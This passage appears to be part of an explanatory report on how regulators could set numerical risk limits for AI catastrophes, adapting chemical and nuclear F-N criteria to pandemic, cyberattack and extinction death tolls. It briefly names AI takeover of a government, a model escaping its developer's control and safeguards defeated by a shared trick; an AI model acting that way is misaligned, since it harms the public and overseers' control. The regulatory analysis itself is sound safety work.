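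xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks. This fits the claim that developers loosen limits when they become inconvenient, but it does not prove it. Stelling and colleagues point out that, without a published explanation for each change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has weakened its commitments or corrected a bad threshold.

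## What a limit line for AI catastrophe would require

The Dutch, British and nuclear limits apply to accidents that would kill tens to thousands of people. An AI catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems, could kill millions, and in the worst case everyone. A limit for such events would need a maximum frequency for each death toll, a decision about whose AI it covers, and a way to check whether a company meets it.

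### Three rules extended to eight billion deaths

The simplest way to get a frequency limit is to extend an existing rule to larger death tolls. The table does this for HSE's working line, the old Dutch line for chemical plants, and Target 9, the British limit on nuclear accidents with 100 or more deaths. Target 9 is a single point, so the table uses the same frequency limit for every higher death toll. Eight billion is roughly the world's population.

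| Rule | Frequency per year, 1 million or more deaths | Frequency per year, 8 billion deaths | Expected deaths per year if extinction is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's working line, 10⁻²/N | 10⁻⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch line for plants, 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Target 9 as a flat cap | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 80,000 |

At eight billion deaths, the strictest and most lenient rules differ by almost 18 orders of magnitude. The gap is already four orders of magnitude at 1,000 deaths, where HSE's line and the flat cap both allow a frequency of 10⁻⁵ and the Dutch line allows 10⁻⁹. The difference in slope adds the rest.

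No regulator designed any of these rules for such death tolls. HSE warned in 2001 that its criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam, and ONR has other controls on the largest nuclear releases. Flanders and Hong Kong allow no accidents with more than 1,000 deaths, so their criteria would forbid any AI system that could cause one, however unlikely.

For extinction, a regulator could use a limit on individual risk, which needs no slope. If an event kills everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying in it equals its frequency. The Dutch limit for homes near a hazardous plant, one in a million per year, would cap the frequency of extinction at 10⁻⁶ per year, ten times stricter than the flat cap. But an individual limit is weak for smaller catastrophes. If a catastrophe killed a million people at random, each person's chance of dying in it would be 1 in 8,000, so the same limit would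 allow one such catastrophe every 125 years.

### A limit for a model, a developer or the industry

HSE's fifty-death criterion usually covers one company's activities on one site. A limit for AI could apply to a model, a developer or the whole industry. Suppose the limit for a million deaths is 10⁻⁸ per year, and five developers each offer ten models. The industry's total risk could be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year if the limit applies to each model, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ if it applies to each developer.

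A developer could evade a limit that applies to each model by splitting one model into several specialised versions, much as the owner of a chemical site could split it between two companies. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, which implies a limit for the whole industry.

Attributing a catastrophe to one developer is also difficult. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting from the legal "but-for" test, under which a model counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. If a terrorist uses one company's model but a rival's would have served as well, neither company's model counts as a cause. Every developer could then report that it adds no risk, although the industry as a whole adds a great deal. A regulator can avoid this by first estimating the whole industry's risk and then dividing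 it among the companies.

The Dutch formula for sharing a national limit is one way to divide a limit among AI developers. With the values used for chemical plants, k = 3 and β = 0.03, a single developer would get a limit of 1/N², and five developers would get 0.2/N² each. At a million deaths, each of the five would have a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹³ per year, which is 200 times the extended line for plants because five developers share the allowance instead of 1,000 plants. If a sixth developer entered the market, everyone's limit would fall to 0.17/N².

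The formula also depends on whose deaths count. Dutch advisers proposed it for deaths in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million people. It would allow all developers together a 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance per year of killing everyone there. If the regulator counted eight billion deaths instead and left the rest of the formula unchanged, the limit would be about 200,000 times stricter, although the catastrophe might be the same.

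The formula assumes that sites fail independently, which is reasonable for filling stations in different towns. AI developers use similar training methods, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat the others' too. Suppose a shared flaw makes all five developers' models fail together, and each failure kills N people. The flaw then kills 5N people at once, and the standard deviation of the yearly death toll is

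5N × √p

instead of the N × √(5p) for independent failures. To meet the same national limit, each developer's frequency would have to be below 0.04/N², a fifth of its limit under independence. If only half of each developer's risk came from the shared flaw, the limit would be 0.067/N².

For extinction the effect is reversed, and linked failures lower the total probability because extinction can happen only once. If each of five developers has a yearly probability p of causing extinction, the total yearly probability is about 5p if their failures are independent and only p if they always happen together. A regulator who doesn't know how closely the failures are linked should therefore assume independence for extinction and a shared flaw for smaller catastrophes.

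### Total risk or the risk that AI adds

People could make biological weapons and attack computer networks before modern AI existed. For such hazards, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that AI causes, and for a new hazard such as loss of control they would limit the total risk. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

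On an F-N graph, this requires two curves, one for the hazard without AI and one for the hazard with it. The frequencies in the table are invented, based on the assumption that AI makes attacks of every size 1.4 times as frequent.

| Deaths | Without AI | With AI | Increase | HSE's working line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 or more | 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
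| 1 million or more | 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

On logarithmic axes, the two curves look almost identical because they are a seventh of a division apart. But the increase is 40 times HSE's line at 100 deaths and 4,000 times the line at a million, so the regulator should plot the increase separately. A limit on the total would not help, because the hazard exceeds the line even without AI, so a developer whose model added nothing would still fail.

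The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If each model may raise the frequency by 10% over the previous one, ten releases could raise it 2.6-fold without any of them breaking the limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning about this "boiling frog" effect. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe, so its baseline cannot rise.

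A baseline fixed at a world without AI would not drift, but it would become harder to estimate every year because nobody could observe that world any more. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes competitors' models, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

AI could also reduce some risks, for example by helping doctors detect outbreaks sooner. Ziosi and colleagues mention an established principle that a new risk is acceptable if an equal or greater reduction in risk has been achieved elsewhere. A regulator who adopted it would have to subtract the lives AI saves. The increase could then be negative, which a logarithmic axis cannot show.

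### Harms that kill nobody

An F-N curve starts at one death. If AI systems permanently took control of a country's government without killing anyone, the event would not appear on the graph. A cyberattack that closed every bank for a month would count only through the deaths it caused.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people may accept a very different level of risk if regulators measure harm to quality of life instead of lives lost. A regulator could draw a separate curve for each harm that has a natural unit, as Switzerland does for polluted water and soil. Cyberattacks on power grids, for example, could have a curve in person-days without electricity. Loss of control has no such unit, because there is no agreed way to say that one AI takeover is ten times as bad as another. A regulator could still limit the probability of a described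 event, but that limit would be a single number instead of a curve.

### How analysts estimate the frequencies

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the details of the method that the previous section described briefly. They first choose scenarios that combine an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. For each scenario, they multiply four factors:

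risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

After estimating the factors without AI, the researchers ask experts how a given test score would change each one. The experts compare and revise their estimates, and each gives a most likely value and a range. A computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and combines them into a distribution for the total.

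The result is a statement such as "there is an X% probability that damage exceeds $Y in a year". This resembles a point on an F-N curve, but it covers a whole year's damage instead of a single event's. Murray and colleagues have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks, where they measure damage in dollars. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also examines how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the total.

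The first three factors determine the frequency. If each is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the frequency is uncertain by a factor of about 50 when the errors are independent, and 1,000 when the experts err in the same direction on all three.

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates at least let analysts find their mistakes. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and the yearly figures stay flat, the analysts know they have to revise it. But this check works only for events that happen often. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI, although the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on their frequency. That bound is weak, because fifty years without a biological attack that killed 1,000 people would rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above 0.06 per year, which is 6,000 times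 the frequency on HSE's line.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes showing such uncertainty with a family of curves that represent different levels of confidence. The regulator then has to decide which curves must stay below the limit. Suppose nine experts estimate the frequency of a million-death catastrophe at 10⁻⁹ per year and a tenth estimates it at 10⁻⁴. The median of 10⁻⁹ is well below HSE's extended line, while the average of about 10⁻⁵ is 1,000 times that line's value.

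Tests of an AI system can give firmer numbers, but for narrower failures. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and that statistical tests put an upper bound on the system's actual rate. Their example is an automatic braking system. The tests make small random changes to an input, measure how close the system comes to an error, and extrapolate from a normal distribution to errors too rare to observe. They acknowledge that these measurements do not always follow a normal distribution. They also exclude deliberate attacks, which many AI catastrophes would involve. Their failure rate is per input, whereas an F-N curve uses frequency per year, so a comparison also requires knowing how heavily the system is used. A chatbot that gave a dangerous answer to one request in a billion would do so about once a day if it received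 a billion requests a day.

### What a trial in a biology laboratory adds

One factor in such models is how much AI helps people who lack expertise. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

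The trial's main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. There were too few successes to show whether AI helped or hindered.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, the value for no effect. But more members of the group with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. They had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

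The researchers' model puts the gain for completing all three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the gain across the three tasks would instead give 1.42³, or about 2.9. Models that multiply many steps may therefore overstate the combined effect.

The trial narrows the effect on a typical task to a range of about 3.5-fold, but it covers only one factor. It does not measure how many people would try to make a weapon, whether they could obtain the materials without a fully equipped laboratory, or what would happen if they released a virus. It tested models from mid-2025, and later models may help more.

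### Forecasts of extinction

Analysts must rely on expert judgement for catastrophes that have never happened. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on, but someone still had to decide whether to launch.

The paper also answers the objection that a big enough disaster would justify forbidding any activity that might cause it, however improbable the disaster. Its answer is that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. A forecast of a 1% chance of extinction from AI before 2100 implies an average of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Even a forecast of 0.1% implies 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the flat cap. To stay within HSE's extended line, the chance for the whole period would have to be below one in ten billion.

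Unlike frequencies of pipe breaks, these forecasts cannot rest on counts of past events, because extinction can happen only once. The chance of extinction may also change greatly from year to year as AI improves. A limit on that chance is therefore a limit on how strongly somebody believes that extinction will happen, so it matters who the forecasters are and whether they would benefit from a particular answer.

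### When the number is smaller than the chance of a mistake

Suppose a developer claims that its model has a yearly probability of 10⁻¹² of causing extinction, which would meet HSE's extended line. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. The developer has calculated the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. But the theory may be wrong, the model may omit something, or somebody may have made an arithmetical error. The full probability is

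P(extinction) = P(extinction if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(extinction if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the probability of extinction at 10⁻¹². If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and extinction would have a probability of one in a million in that case, the possibility of a flaw adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ to the total probability. That is 1,000 times the claimed figure, so halving the claimed figure would make practically no difference to the total.

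The example uses an optimistic error rate. Ord used the retraction rate at high-impact journals, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, as a rough guide to how often scientific arguments fail, according to Reason magazine's report of his talk, *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*.

The second product also depends on how likely extinction is if the argument fails. Ord and his colleagues tested their idea on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument for this were wrong, a disaster would still be very unlikely, because most ways a physics calculation can fail do not end with the Earth's destruction. Ord and his colleagues concluded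 only that the risk was larger than the official estimates. For a very capable AI, however, a flaw in the safety argument could mean that nothing prevents a disaster.

A developer could reduce the chance of a mistake by giving several arguments. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the probability that all are flawed is one in a million for two independent arguments and 10⁻¹² for four. But arguments about the same model often rely on the same tests and the same theory, so they are unlikely to be independent. Checking an AI against a limit far below one in a million would therefore mainly test the developer's arguments and reveal little about the AI. Neither the Dutch nor the HSE figure for extinction could serve as a pass mark.

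### Kent's critique of the collider bounds

Physicists had already debated an acceptable chance of destroying the world. In 1999, two groups examined the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) before it opened in the United States. Some people feared that it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn everything it touched into more of itself. There were good theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but the groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years. From this, one group calculated an upper bound on the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years. The bound ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on its assumptions. The other group used the observed rate of exploding stars and gave 2 × 10⁻⁸ as its main bound.

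That second group called its bound safe and stringent. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The same calculation gave 60,000 for the other group's weakest bound. Kent thought the government would never have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that the second group's bound alone therefore could not show that the collider was safe. The head of a panel at the European laboratory CERN, which was planning similar experiments, called the multiplication absurd.

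The physicists had an upper bound on the risk rather than an estimate of it, since everything they observed was consistent with zero risk. Kent argues that a decision maker who has only a bound should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were equal to it. The same test applies to a developer who finds no dangerous behaviour in a model, because that finding also gives only a bound. The developer's bound is usually much weaker, because the physicists could draw on billions of years of similar events in nature and there is no such record for AI systems.

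Kent then asked what bound would match existing policy. British guidance on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing risk until it was below 10⁻⁶ per year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If the most that policy allows is a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing about five people, then keeping expected deaths the same limits the probability of an event that kills all six billion people to about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. This corresponds to a limit line of 5 × 10⁻⁶/N, which is 2,000 times stricter than HSE's.

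The conversion is open to dispute. The guidance limited the risk to each person in the most exposed group, which could number from a few to a few hundred. With 300 people instead of five, Kent's method would give a limit 60 times higher. As a limit on individual risk, the guidance would allow extinction at 10⁻⁶ per year. Kent's figure also depends on the claim that total deaths matter and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. He presents this as a principle of risk analysis, but most surveys of people's choices have found no such aversion to large accidents.

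Kent's argument from expected deaths is stronger, because it does not need an exponent above 1. Anyone who counts every death equally has to treat a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people as seriously as 120 certain deaths. Kent accepts that benefits may justify a less strict limit, but points out that people who call a risk negligible are not claiming that its benefits outweigh it.

He also rejects the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural one. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and Kent puts the resulting chance of extinction at about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per year. He objects that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes. The test is simple, and 10⁻⁹ is less extreme than Kent's own figure, but an argument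 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed could not establish a risk as low as 10⁻⁹ either.

People have accepted much higher risks in wartime. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made up the figure, but Kent takes it as evidence of the risk Compton found acceptable. Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable risk bounds before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it.

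### Extinction at the right-hand end of the graph

An F-N graph for the whole world ends at about eight billion deaths. On its logarithmic axis, a catastrophe that kills 7.9 billion people is almost at the same point as one that kills everyone, even though the first would leave 100 million survivors who could rebuild a civilisation.

Kent also considers counting the people who would never be born. If ten billion people live at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity could survive another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives. This is about ten million times his earlier figure, so the allowed frequency falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. He admits that the calculation is crude and controversial, because it is unclear who loses anything when people are never born.

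The result is close to the 1.6 × 10⁻²³ from the Dutch line, but for an unrelated reason. The Dutch exponent gives extra weight to every accident with more than one death, whereas Kent's calculation adds weight only for extinction. A regulator that regards extinction as uniquely bad can set a separate limit for it and choose the slope for survivable accidents on other grounds, so it does not need a steep line that also penalises accidents with 50 deaths.

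### Four ways to use a limit

A sloped line sets a maximum frequency for every death toll, so one rule covers both a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people and a pandemic that kills a million. HSE's line reaches 10⁻⁶ per year at 10,000 deaths. Beyond that, the required frequencies are so low that no developer could credibly show that it meets them. The regulator could make the line flat from there on, which would give extinction the same 10⁻⁶ as the individual limit. Somebody might be able to check compliance with that limit, but it would be less strict, allowing 8,000 expected deaths per year from extinction alone.

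A single point would require less than a full limit line. xAI's threshold of 100 deaths would become such a point if the company replaced "non-trivial risk", which Stelling and colleagues criticise as undefined, with a frequency such as Britain's nuclear limit of 10⁻⁵ per year. Accidents that kill about 100 people would also probably happen before much larger ones, so regulators could learn from them. But a single point would apply the same frequency limit to an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills eight billion.

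A cap could apply to an event that comes before the deaths, as the American cap on core-damage frequency does for reactors. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the French figure is ten times stricter, and that nuclear regulators leave it to operators to prove that their plants are safe. For AI, the event might be the theft of a model or a model's escape from its developer's control. Such events should be more common than catastrophes, so their frequency should be easier to estimate from experience. Nuclear engineers have also studied how often a damaged core leads to deaths, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a stolen model, so a cap on thefts would imply no particular limit on deaths.

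Koessler and colleagues prefer to use the limit mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add 10⁻⁴ per year to the frequency of biological attacks that kill 10,000 or more people, and this frequency rises in proportion to novices' success rate in the laboratory. If such attacks would happen at a frequency of 10⁻³ per year without AI, the limit allows AI to multiply the success rate by at most 1.1. If the frequency without AI is 10⁻⁵ per year, it allows a factor of up to 11.

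In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for a typical task was 0.74 to 2.62. This is far below the threshold of 11, so the models of mid-2025 would pass if the lower baseline is right. The interval includes the threshold of 1.1, so the trial doesn't show whether they would pass if the higher baseline is right. Researchers would need a trial with about 50,000 participants to detect reliably that AI had raised the share of people who complete the whole sequence from 6% to 6.6%. About 2,500 would be enough to detect the same relative increase for growing cells, where more than half of the internet group succeeded.
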